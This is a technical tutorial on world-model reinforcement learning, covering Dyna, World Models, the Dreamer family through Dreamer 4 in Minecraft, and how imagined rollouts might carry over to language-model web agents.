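# Dreamer-style imagined rollouts for long-horizon control and their transfer to language-model agents

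## Background: learning by acting and learning from a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next given its current state and an action. These agents can practise on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards that they generate with the world model, without acting in the real environment. Researchers have used this method to train agents for video games and robots. More recently, they have tried to apply it to agents built on large language models, which use websites and software by reading text and issuing commands.

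### The basic terms in one maze

A small maze from Sutton's 1990 paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, illustrates the basic terms. The maze is a grid of six by nine squares, some of them blocked, with a start square and a goal square. The state is the square the agent occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The reward is 1 for a move into the goal and 0 for every other move. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the initial policy is little better than random. The shortest route takes 14 moves, so the task horizon, the number of actions between the start of the task and the reward that counts, is 14.

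The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the move into the goal has a return of 1, the move before it 0.9, and the first move of the 14-move route about 0.25. The first move of a 20-move route would have a return of about 0.14, so a discounting agent prefers the shorter route. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T behaves as if it expected to live for about T steps, or about 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

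A critic, or value function, estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to its current policy. In the maze, the critic assigns each square a number, high near the goal and low far from it. Methods that train a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods.

Distant rewards are hard to learn from, and the trouble starts with finding them. An agent that moves at random will stumble on the goal of a small maze sooner or later, but if a task needs hundreds of correct actions before anything comes back, random behaviour will practically never succeed. Once a reward does arrive, the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserved the credit. It could wait until the end of the trip and credit every action with the full return. But then an accident anywhere along the way changes the credit of every action before it, and the estimates become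 very noisy. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by correcting the critic after every single step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the critic's estimate for the current state, s′ is the next state, and η sets the size of the correction. The estimates are less noisy, but the reward's effect spreads slowly to earlier states. If all values start at zero, the first trip to the goal changes only the value of the last square before it, and the second trip carries the change one square further back. Sutton's agent, in its plain trial-and-error form, added only one step to its policy per trip. Discounting also weakens the effect of distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away is scaled down to about 0.00004 of its original size.

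### Learning a model, and two uses for it

In the model-free learning described so far, the agent improves its policy and critic directly from what happened, without trying to predict the next state. A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write the world model as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and an action.

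The main argument for the extra work of learning a model is that the agent needs less real experience. Murphy notes that leading model-free methods for Atari video games use millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. He also notes that OpenAI's robot-hand controller needed a hundred years of simulated data to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that real practice in robotics and driving can also be slow, expensive or dangerous. Oh adds that the agent can keep its model when the goal changes and replace only the reward, because the environment still responds to actions in the same way.

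However, every learned model is wrong somewhere. A policy that improves inside the model will drift towards states where nobody has collected data, and the model's predictions are unreliable there. Murphy therefore recommends alternating between learning by acting and learning from the model, so that the improving policy gathers new data in the states it now visits.

An agent can use a world model to train a policy on imagined experience. The policy acts inside the model, and the agent updates the policy and critic on the results much as it would on real ones. In the real environment, the policy can then choose an action immediately, without simulating first. An agent can also use the model for decision-time lookahead, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Just before choosing, the agent simulates candidate actions from its current situation, takes the one with the best predicted outcome,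 observes what happens, and simulates again.

Lookahead tailors the choice of action to the current situation and handles changing goals well, since one can train the model on data without rewards and supply a reward later. But it requires computation at every decision. Trying every sequence of 14 moves in Sutton's maze would mean simulating about 268 million sequences (4¹⁴). Practical systems therefore simulate only some of the options, stop partway, and use a critic to score the situation reached. Training on imagined experience moves the computation to before the agent acts, but errors in the model end up in the policy. Some systems do both. DeepMind's MuZero searches ahead in a learned model of a game and trains its policy network to reproduce the search results.

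### From Dyna to World Models

The maze comes from Sutton's work on Dyna, an early design for training on both real and imagined moves. After each real move, the agent updates its critic, policy and world model. It then takes k imagined moves. For each one, it picks a state and an action, gets the next state and reward from the world model, and updates the critic and policy as it would after a real move.

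Sutton compared agents that made k = 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical moves per real move, averaging over 100 runs. With k = 100, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. The reason is visible halfway through the second trip, when the agent without a model had learned only the last step, while the agent with k = 100 had a policy covering much of the maze. Dyna's imagined rollouts were only one step long, but they worked for a 14-step task because the critic passed the value of the goal back from square to square between rollouts. Rollouts can therefore be much shorter than the task horizon.

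Sutton also ran experiments in which the maze changed during learning, which are more relevant to the web. In one, he closed the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The original Dyna agent received almost no reward from then on, while two variants that learned a value for each pair of state and action found the detour after about 800 steps. In the other, he opened a shortcut and left the old route alone. Only one agent found it, a variant with a bonus for trying actions it had long neglected. The others had no reason to look for it because they could still reach the goal using their outdated models. In his overview of the following year, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton acknowledges that learned models will often be incorrect. The maze was an easy case in other respects, because the agent always had the exact state and the states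 were few enough to list in a table.

Such a table isn't possible for pixel images, so Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) compresses each image first. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this work was the first to make this kind of training succeed at scale from pixels, and its design goes back to a controller-plus-model system that Schmidhuber proposed in 1990. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber noted that most model-based methods of the time learned a model but still trained the policy in the real environment. For one task, they trained the controller only in the learned model.

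The task was a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for every time step survived. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, and an average of 750 counts as solving it. The procedure had these steps:

1. Record 10,000 episodes of random play.
2. Train a network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, a latent state that stands in for the image.
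3. Train a second, recurrent network to predict a probability distribution over the next latent state, and whether the player dies.
4. Let a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, play inside the second network's predictions, and improve it with an evolutionary search that varies those numbers and favours the versions that survive longest.
5. Put the controller into the real game.

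How well this worked depended on one setting, the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the predictions.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned simulator | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the noisy simulator where it had learned, and scored well above the pass mark, though scores varied widely between episodes (standard deviation 556). At 0.10 it was nearly perfect in the simulator but did worse in the real game than random play, which averages 210. The simulator had become almost deterministic at this setting, and its monsters never fired. In some early runs the controller also found movements that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These are examples of model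 exploitation, in which a policy learns to score well through errors in the world model without improving in the real environment. Adding randomness to the simulator made its errors harder to exploit.

The table also suggests a limit to training without the real environment. The setting with the best simulated score had the worst real score, so choosing 1.15 required testing in the real environment. Random play provided enough data to train the model because the game is simple. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the controller collects new data as it improves and the model learns from that data. The later Dreamer agents use such a loop and add a critic.

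### One step of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps by reading observations and issuing actions. *AMBER* (2026) describes the common scheme for websites. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot or a text outline of the page. It then writes its reasoning, which changes nothing on the site but affects what follows. Finally, it writes an action, and the browser carries it out.

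One example is WebShop, a simulated store that researchers use to test agents. It has 1.18 million real products and 12,087 shopping instructions from crowd workers, according to *MELLON* (2026). The agent in *ZeroHero* (2026) receives the instruction, the text of the current page and up to four recent pairs of observation and action. It must reply with a brief explanation and exactly one command, either search[…] with keywords or click[…] with a button, product or option on the page. Suppose the instruction asks for a medium blue cotton shirt for under 30 dollars, where medium is the size, and the page lists search results. The model might reason that the third shirt matches on colour, fabric and price but that the size still has to be chosen, and then click on that shirt. The store then returns the product page for the next step.

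In the maze's terms, the language model is the policy. The page is only an observation because the full state includes things the page does not show. This is one reason to give the agent some of its history. The reward tends to come late. *AMBER* uses a task reward of 0 or 1, and *Shopping Companion* (2026) judges success by the final recommendation, which must meet every stated need and match every stored preference of the user. An agent that picks the wrong size early may see only a failure at the end, with no indication of which click caused it.

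### Closed and open environments

In a board game such as chess, the rules fix which moves are legal, both players see the whole position, and they can start a new game at any time. A simulated robot has infinitely many possible states because its joint angles vary continuously, but its joints, motors and physics stay the same, and the experimenter can reset it at any time. WebShop is closer to these environments than to the live web because it has only a few types of page, and the same action on the same page always gives the same result.

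An open environment has no fixed list of states or actions, part of its state is hidden from the agent, and others can change it. In a real online shop, for example, stock levels and pricing rules are stored on a server, other customers can buy the last medium shirt, and the owner can redesign the checkout page overnight. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes a similar setting, in which page states are partly hidden and the results of interactions are partly random. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) adds that real environments, unlike many standard benchmarks, may offer neither easy resets nor accurate simulators. After a real purchase, an agent cannot return to the same moment to find out what another click would have done.

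The method works in games and in robot control. For it to work for an agent on the web, the model would have to predict the consequences that matter for choosing an action, including on pages that only a better policy would reach. It would also have to recognise success and failure correctly, or the policy will learn to exploit its errors, like the agent that learned to make imagined fireballs vanish. Imagined steps would have to reach far enough, with or without a critic, to connect a click with a result many pages later, and they would have to use fewer resources than real steps. The model would also have to adapt as sites change. Sutton's first Dyna agent failed to adapt to change even in a maze of 54 squares.

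## Training a policy inside a learned model: the Dreamer procedure

Dreamer is a family of agents that began with *Dream to Control* (2019), by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues. Its model keeps learning from new data as the policy improves, in the kind of loop that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder tasks. Dreamer also adds a critic so that short imagined rollouts can train a policy for long tasks. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes Dreamer as Sutton's Dyna framework in a pixel-based setting.

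Dreamer has three main versions. The first controlled simulated robots from camera images. DreamerV2, presented in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), played Atari games at human level. DreamerV3 handles both kinds of task, and many others, with one configuration. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which appeared in Nature in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

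### The loop

The 2019 version trains as follows:

1. Play five episodes with random actions, and store every image, action and reward.
2. Draw 50 stored sequences of 50 steps each, and train the world model to predict them.
3. From each of the 2,500 recorded steps in that batch, let the policy act inside the world model for 15 steps.
4. Use these imagined rollouts to train the critic and the actor, which is the network that serves as the policy.
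5. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 4, play one real episode with the current policy, adding some random noise to its actions. Store the episode and return to step 2.

Step 3 uses branched rollouts, which are short imagined rollouts that start from states recorded in the real environment. An episode in these robot tasks lasts 1,000 steps, but each imagined rollout lasts only 15, which limits how much prediction errors can build up. The agent can still practise the end of a task by starting from recorded states near the end. In the real environment, the policy picks each action without lookahead.

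DreamerV3 collects data and trains at the same time. The replay ratio sets how many stored steps the agent trains on for each new step it takes. On Atari, a replay ratio of 32 means one update for every 128 game frames, or 1.5 million updates over 200 million frames.

### The recurrent state-space model

All three versions use a recurrent state-space model, which Hafner and others had developed for an earlier agent called PlaNet. The model represents each moment as a latent state s with two parts. The deterministic part, h, is a memory that a recurrent network updates at every step. The stochastic part, z, is a random sample that covers what the memory does not determine. For example, when an agent walks round a corner in a game, h can retain information about a tree it just passed that is now out of view. But h does not determine whether a monster is waiting round the corner, so the model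 needs a probability distribution for that.

For each step t of a recorded sequence, the model computes:

- the memory, from the previous step: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- an encoding of the current image xₜ: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- a guess at that encoding, without the image: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- from hₜ and zₜ, a predicted reward rₜ, a continuation flag cₜ and a reconstruction of the image

Here a is the action, and ~ means "sampled from". The continuation flag is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

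The model needs the guess to imagine future steps because the encoder requires an image, and an imagined future has none. During training, the model therefore produces both the encoding and the guess, and learns to bring them closer together. In an imagined rollout, it uses only the guess. The actor chooses an action, the recurrent network updates the memory, and the model samples a new ẑ. The reward and continuation heads (small networks attached to the latent state) then predict the agent's reward and whether the episode would have ended.

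In DreamerV3, the loss that training minimises at each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

with these three terms:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

The prediction loss L_pred is low when the latent state contains enough information to recover the image, the reward and the continuation flag. The other two terms regularise the latent state. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg (stop-gradient) holds its argument fixed during the update. L_dyn therefore moves the guess towards the encoding, while L_rep moves the encoding towards the guess, making it easier to predict. L_rep has only a tenth of the weight because the guesses are poor early in training and would drag the encodings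 towards them. Hafner and colleagues introduced this unequal weighting in DreamerV2 as KL balancing.

The encoder could minimize these two terms by giving every image the same encoding. The guess would then always be right, but the latent state would contain no information about the image. The floor of 1 in both formulas makes this less likely. Once the divergence drops below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), the terms stop affecting the update, and training concentrates on prediction.

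The versions differ in the form of z. The first Dreamer used 30 continuous numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. DreamerV2 replaced them with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible values. In a comparison on 55 Atari games, the categorical version did better on 42 and worse on 8. Hafner and colleagues do not know why, but one of their hypotheses is that a Gaussian's single peak makes it a poor fit for abrupt changes, such as entering a new room or an enemy vanishing from the screen.

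### Why latent imagination is cheap

The model reconstructs images only while it learns from recorded experience. During imagination it passes small vectors from step to step instead, so DreamerV2 can run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single GPU. With 15 steps per rollout, each update uses 37,500 imagined states. Over a full Atari run of 200 million frames, the agent learned from 468 billion imagined states and 50 million real inputs, a ratio of nearly 10,000 to 1.

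SimPLe, an earlier agent that learned Atari games by predicting the pixels of each frame, needed 40 days of computation on one GPU for 4 million frames. DreamerV2 needed 10 days for 200 million. The two agents differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to DreamerV2's latent state.

Training a policy also saves computation compared with lookahead. PlaNet used the same world model as the first Dreamer but had no policy network, and searched for a good sequence of actions each time it acted. Hafner and colleagues report that PlaNet took 11 hours per million environment steps and Dreamer took about 3.

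### How value reaches the first action

A 15-step rollout will often contain no reward at all. The critic fills the gap by estimating the return from the states that the rollout reaches. Dreamer combines these estimates with the predicted rewards in a quantity called the λ-return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state and γ is the discount factor. At the last state of the rollout, R is simply the critic's estimate v, and the agent works backwards from there. The setting λ controls how much the calculation trusts the critic at each intermediate step. With λ = 0, only the estimate for the very next state counts, which gives the temporal-difference target from the maze. With λ = 1, the calculation ignores every estimate except the last. All versions of Dreamer use λ = 0.95. (The Nature paper prints vₜ where the 2023 preprint and the DreamerV2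 paper have vₜ₊₁. The formula here follows the earlier papers.)

As an example, suppose a three-step rollout passes through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. All rewards are 0, the episode continues throughout, and γ = 0.997, as in DreamerV3. The critic values s₄ at 10 but s₂ and s₃ at 0, because it has learned nothing about them yet.

| State | Calculation | λ-return |
|---|---|---|
| s₄ | critic's estimate | 10 |
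| s₃ | 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10) | 9.97 |
| s₂ | 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 9.97) | 9.44 |
| s₁ | 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 9.44) | 8.94 |

The credit for the first action is therefore 8.94, although the agent has seen no reward in the rollout. With λ = 0, the credit would have been 0, because the calculation would have stopped at the critic's estimate of 0 for s₂. As the critic trains on these targets, its estimates for s₃ and s₂ rise to 9.97 and 9.94, and the return at s₁ settles at 9.91, which is 10 discounted over three steps.

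If the model predicts that the episode ends at the second step, perhaps because the player dies, the continuation flag c₂ is 0 and the value of 10 no longer reaches s₂ or s₁.

The critic learns the value of 10 from other rollouts, which start from recorded states close to a reward and raise its estimates nearby. Rollouts that end in those states then pass the value further back, up to 15 steps at a time. Value spread the same way in Sutton's maze, but one square at a time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward a thousand steps away keeps about 5% of its size, far more than at γ = 0.99.

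This arrangement makes the agent depend heavily on its critic. In a full 15-step rollout, the critic's estimate for the final state has a weight of 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, before discounting. If the critic overestimates the value of the states at the end of the rollouts, the actor will learn from inflated returns even if the world model predicts every step correctly.

### Training the critic and the actor

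The critic learns to predict the λ-returns. Because these targets include the critic's own estimates, its errors can reinforce themselves. To guard against this, DreamerV2 computes the targets with a copy of the critic that it refreshes every 100 updates. DreamerV3 computes them with the current critic, but also trains the critic to stay close to the predictions of a second copy, whose parameters are a running average of the critic's past parameters.

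DreamerV3 trains its critic on recorded sequences as well as imagined rollouts, giving the recorded sequences a lower weight of 0.3. This helps in environments where rewards are hard to predict. The critic therefore learns partly from real rewards, while the actor learns only from imagined rollouts, as Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) note in *R2-Dreamer*.

The losses from imagined rollouts do not update the world model. Otherwise, training could raise the imagined return by making the model's predictions more optimistic, without improving the policy. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) keeps this separation in its Dreamer-based agents.

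The method for updating the actor has changed more than any other part of the procedure. The first Dreamer differentiated through its world model, which it could do because the model consists of neural networks. The λ-return depends on the imagined states, which depend on the actions, so the agent can calculate how a little more torque at the first step would change the value 15 steps later and adjust the actor accordingly. A real environment does not provide these derivatives. To let the derivatives pass through a random action, the actor outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, draws the noise ε separately, and computes the action as tanh(μ + σε).

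Differentiating through the learned model works well when actions vary smoothly, like torques, but some actions are discrete, like firing or not firing in an Atari game. To differentiate through these choices, the straight-through method treats the sampled action as if it were a smooth function of its probability. The resulting updates have little noise but are biased, so they can consistently point in a slightly wrong direction.

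DreamerV2 therefore adds an older method, Reinforce, which doesn't differentiate through the model. It samples an action, compares the λ-return with the critic's estimate for the starting state, and makes the action more likely if the return was higher. Suppose the critic had valued s₁ in the example at 6. The action that earned 8.94 is 2.94 better than expected, so its probability goes up. Another action might lead to a final state worth 4 instead of 10. Its return would be 3.58, or 2.42 worse than expected, so its probability goes down. These updates are unbiased but noisy. Imagined rollouts take little compute, so the agent can average over thousands of them to reduce the noise.

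DreamerV2 can train its policy with Reinforce, by differentiating through the model, or with a mix of the two. Hafner and colleagues found that Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari, while differentiating through the model worked substantially better on continuous control. When they removed Reinforce on Atari, scores fell on 44 of the 55 games and rose on 5. They suspect that the bias of the straight-through method caused the drop.

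The 2023 preprint on DreamerV3 kept this split between discrete and continuous actions. The Nature version uses Reinforce for both. At each imagined step, the actor maximises

sg((Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH[π(· | sₜ)]

where π is the policy and S is a measure of the typical size of returns. H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions, so the second term rewards exploration. The switch fits the aim of DreamerV3, since a single update rule removes a decision that users would otherwise have to make for each kind of task. The division by S probably made it easier, because the size of a Reinforce update grows with the size of the returns.

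### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Hyperparameters are settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the weight η in the formula above. DreamerV2 needed different values for Atari and for robot control. For example, η was ten times as large on Atari, and the weight on the KL term was a tenth as large. Differences in scale are the main obstacle to using one set of values everywhere. One environment may give rewards of 0.01 and another rewards in the thousands, and a setting that suits the first can make learning unstable in the second. DreamerV3 uses several normalisation techniques to handle these differences.

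One is a function called symlog, which compresses large numbers of either sign:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 1,000 into 6.9 but barely changes 0.1. DreamerV3 applies it to inputs that are lists of numbers, such as joint angles, and to the reconstruction targets for those inputs.

To predict rewards and returns, the networks output probabilities over a fixed set of values rather than a single number. The values are closely spaced near zero and increasingly far apart further out, and the prediction is their probability-weighted average. A training target that falls between two values is split between them. If the neighbouring values are 8 and 10, a target of 8.5 becomes 75% on 8 and 25% on 10. The size of each update then depends only on the probabilities, not on the magnitude of the return. The critic can also represent a return that could be either very high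 or close to zero, depending on luck.

S in the actor's formula is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. Using percentiles keeps a few unusually easy episodes from setting the scale. DreamerV3 divides by S only if S is greater than 1. When the agent has found little reward, returns are near zero and mostly noise, and scaling them up would overwhelm the exploration term, which the agent still needs to find reward.

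Two smaller measures prevent instability. The model mixes a 1% uniform component into its categorical distributions so that no outcome has a probability of zero. The reward head and the critic start with output weights of zero because large random predictions early in training can delay learning.

Hafner and colleagues tested the result in eight domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Budget in environment steps | Result |
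|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million | Above MuZero |
| ProcGen (games with randomised levels) | 16 | 50 million | Above the best specialised agent |
| DMLab (3D mazes and similar) | 30 | 100 million | Above agents that had 1 billion steps |
| Atari with little data | 26 | 400,000 | Below EfficientZero, above the rest |
| Robot control from joint readings | 20 | 1 million | Level with the best |
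| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million | Best |
| BSuite (tests of single abilities) | 23 | Varies | Best |
| Minecraft diamonds | 1 | 100 million | First success without human data or a curriculum |

DreamerV3's hyperparameters are not quite fixed across benchmarks. Hafner and colleagues chose the replay ratio to fit each benchmark's budget. In the 2024 revision of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, it ranges from 32 on Atari to 1,024 on BSuite, and the robot tasks use a smaller network for speed. The comparison with other algorithms also counts environment steps, not computation. DreamerV3 beat PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, in every domain, but PPO runs about ten times as fast unless the environment is the bottleneck.

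Earlier versions of Dreamer had already shown that it could learn from less real experience. On 20 robot tasks, the first Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps. D4PG, the best model-free agent at the time, averaged 786 after 100 million. PlaNet, which used the same world model but no critic, averaged 333. It came close to Dreamer on a walking task where quick reactions are enough (945 against 962), but scored only 0.6 against Dreamer's 812 on a task in which the agent must swing up a pole and receives a reward only once the pole is balanced. On Atari, DreamerV2 then reached a median score of 2.15 times that of a professional games tester, while Rainbow, a strong model-free agent, reached 1.47.

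Imagined rollouts do little to help an agent find a reward in the first place, because the world model can only predict rewards of a kind the agent has already encountered. In the 2024 revision, DreamerV3 scores 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, compared with 2,368 for PPO and 4,753 for a human player. On Pitfall, it scores 0, compared with 6,464 for the human.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

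Minecraft was the hardest test of a long task. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player first has to collect or make 11 other items, and then find a diamond deep underground. These items start with a log, include a crafting table and several tools, and end with an iron pickaxe. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image, its inventory and its health, and chooses among 25 actions. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it gets each of the 12 items, including the diamond, in an episode, and tiny rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health.

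Hafner and colleagues made the game easier in two ways. Crafting takes a single action instead of a series of mouse movements, and blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, the player has to hold down a button for hundreds of steps to break a block. A policy that picks at random among 25 actions would hold the button for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps per second. None of the three model-free algorithms in the comparison found any, although the best reached the iron pickaxe. According to the project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, the first diamond came at 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Training took about nine days on one GPU, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel. In the 2023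 preprint, only 24 of 40 agents found a diamond.

At the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to the 2024 revision. Its average return was 9.1, so it typically completed most of the list before failing.

An earlier system, VPT, had obtained diamonds using recordings of human players and 720 GPUs running for nine days. VPT faced a somewhat harder task than DreamerV3, because it had to craft with the mouse and break blocks at normal speed. DreamerV3's 100 million steps of practice would also be infeasible in many real settings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) later presented Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds by learning from recordings alone.

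### Which learning signals matter

A world model could in principle learn just from rewards, keeping only the information that helps to predict them. MuZero's model works much like this. For Dreamer, the evidence points the other way. In the 2019 experiments, predicting rewards alone was not enough to learn the robot tasks, and reconstructing images worked best. For DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues switched off one component at a time on Atari. The score in this table is the average across games as a fraction of the human world record, with each game capped at 1:

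| Version of DreamerV2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 |
| Rewards do not shape the latent state | 0.24 |
| Gaussian latent state | 0.19 |
| No KL balancing | 0.16 |
| Actor without Reinforce | 0.15 |
| Images do not shape the latent state | 0.01 |

The agent learned almost nothing without the learning signal from images, but removing the learning signal from rewards lowered its overall performance very little and improved it on 15 games.

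DreamerV3 shows the same pattern. On 14 varied tasks, its performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. A plausible explanation is that rewards are often zero for long stretches and provide little training signal, while every image contains thousands of numbers to predict. The reliance on reconstruction also means that much of the world model's training does not require rewards. Every normalisation device helped on average, though each mattered only on some tasks. KL balancing and the floor on the KL terms contributed most, followed by return scaling and the probability format for rewards and values.

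However, reconstruction gives every pixel the same importance, so a model can reconstruct the picture almost perfectly and still lose the one object that matters. DreamerV2 did comparatively badly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel.

Recent work suggests that the model needs a rich signal from its observations, but this signal doesn't have to be pixels. Morihira and colleagues removed the image decoder from DreamerV3 and left the actor and critic unchanged. Their model learns to match its latent state to the encoder's compact summary of the image. A second loss term discourages features from duplicating one another, which prevents the model from mapping every image to the same summary. The agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 simulated robot tasks and 50 tasks with a robot arm, and trained 1.59 times as fast. It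 did substantially better on tasks where the researchers had shrunk the important objects, in one case to a third of their normal size.

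## Learning a long task from recordings alone: Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

The first three versions of Dreamer kept collecting real experience, and Hafner explained on the podcast TalkRL that this corrected flaws in their world models. An agent that could break a robot or spend real money while it learns may not be able to collect experience this way. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues presented in September 2025, learns from a fixed set of recordings and acts in the real environment only when the researchers test it.

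The recordings are 2,541 hours of Minecraft that OpenAI paid people to play for its VPT project. They contain video at 20 frames per second, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as crafting a tool. Dreamer 4 uses the same controls as the players, without the simplified crafting and block breaking that DreamerV3 had. It also has to read its inventory from the screen.

### The three phases

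**Pretraining the world model.** The recurrent state-space model in earlier Dreamer versions was fast but hard to scale to such varied data. Dreamer 4 replaces it with two transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The tokenizer compresses each frame into a latent state of 256 × 32 numbers, and the dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the preceding frames and actions. Together they have 2 billion parameters.

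**Fine-tuning with policy and reward heads.** Dreamer 4 then adds a policy head and a reward head to the dynamics model. The policy head learns to copy recorded actions (behaviour cloning). The reward head learns to predict when a player completes a task, with the event log as ground truth. Both heads receive a label for the current task, one of 20 such as "mine log" or "craft stone pickaxe".

Two precautions keep the predicted video realistic. The task label affects the two heads but not the predicted frames. Otherwise, the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the label is "mine diamond", whatever the player does. The researchers also train video prediction on clips drawn evenly from all the recordings, because a world model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often. They clone behaviour only from clips in which a player completes a task.

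**Imagination training.** The researchers freeze the transformers and add a critic. The policy acts inside the world model, starting from recorded situations, and the reward head scores the results. The critic learns from λ-returns, as in earlier versions, but the policy has a new loss to minimise:

L = (0.5/|D⁻|) Σ ln π(a | s) − (0.5/|D⁺|) Σ ln π(a | s) + (0.3/N) Σ KL[π(· | s) ‖ π_prior(· | s)]

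D⁺ contains the imagined steps whose return was at least as high as the critic's estimate, and D⁻ contains the rest. The first two sums run over D⁻ and D⁺, and training on them makes the actions in D⁻ less likely and those in D⁺ more likely. The size of the difference between the return and the estimate doesn't matter, so an action slightly better than estimated counts as much as one that was far better. This removes the need for DreamerV3's return scaling and stops tasks with large returns from dominating the others. The third sum runs over all N steps and penalizes departures from the recorded behaviour.

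### Why predicting clean frames limits drift

The dynamics model generates each frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it over several passes. Video generators usually learn to predict the difference between the clean data and the noise. Because that target contains the noise, the network has to produce a lot of fine, random-looking detail, and it will get some of it wrong. When the model generates a long video frame by frame, each new frame builds on the errors in the previous ones, so the errors grow, which is called compounding error.

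Dreamer 4 predicts the clean latent state instead. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this target is easier to predict because it has more structure, which leaves fewer small errors to accumulate. They also add a little noise to the past frames the model uses as context, so that it tolerates small flaws in its own output.

They measured the effect with the Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much generated videos differ statistically from real ones. Predicting clean states on its own only reduced the distance from 329 to 326. It fell to 151 when they also measured the training error on the clean states. With all other improvements in place, the final model scored 57, compared with 124 for a version that used the usual target. However, they computed the distance on chunks of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so it measures whether the picture decays but not whether a wall is still there when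 the player looks back.

Imagination training also needs a fast model. An ordinary diffusion model with 64 passes per frame generated 0.8 frames per second on one GPU. Dreamer 4 needs only four passes per frame because it also learns to take large denoising steps that match the result of several small ones. Together with a more efficient transformer, this raises the speed to 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the game runs.

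### People playing inside the model

To test whether the model responds correctly to actions, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it with mouse and keyboard. The person attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace, and completed 14. The person completed 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, and none in Lucid, another such model. Oasis tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks, so a policy trained in it could learn that a few blocks are enough to build a wall.

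The test is small, and the researchers chose the tasks. The player was also trying to use the model as a game, whereas a policy in training will exploit any error that raises its reward. But the test does cover actions that nobody had recorded in that situation, which a comparison with recorded video can't do.

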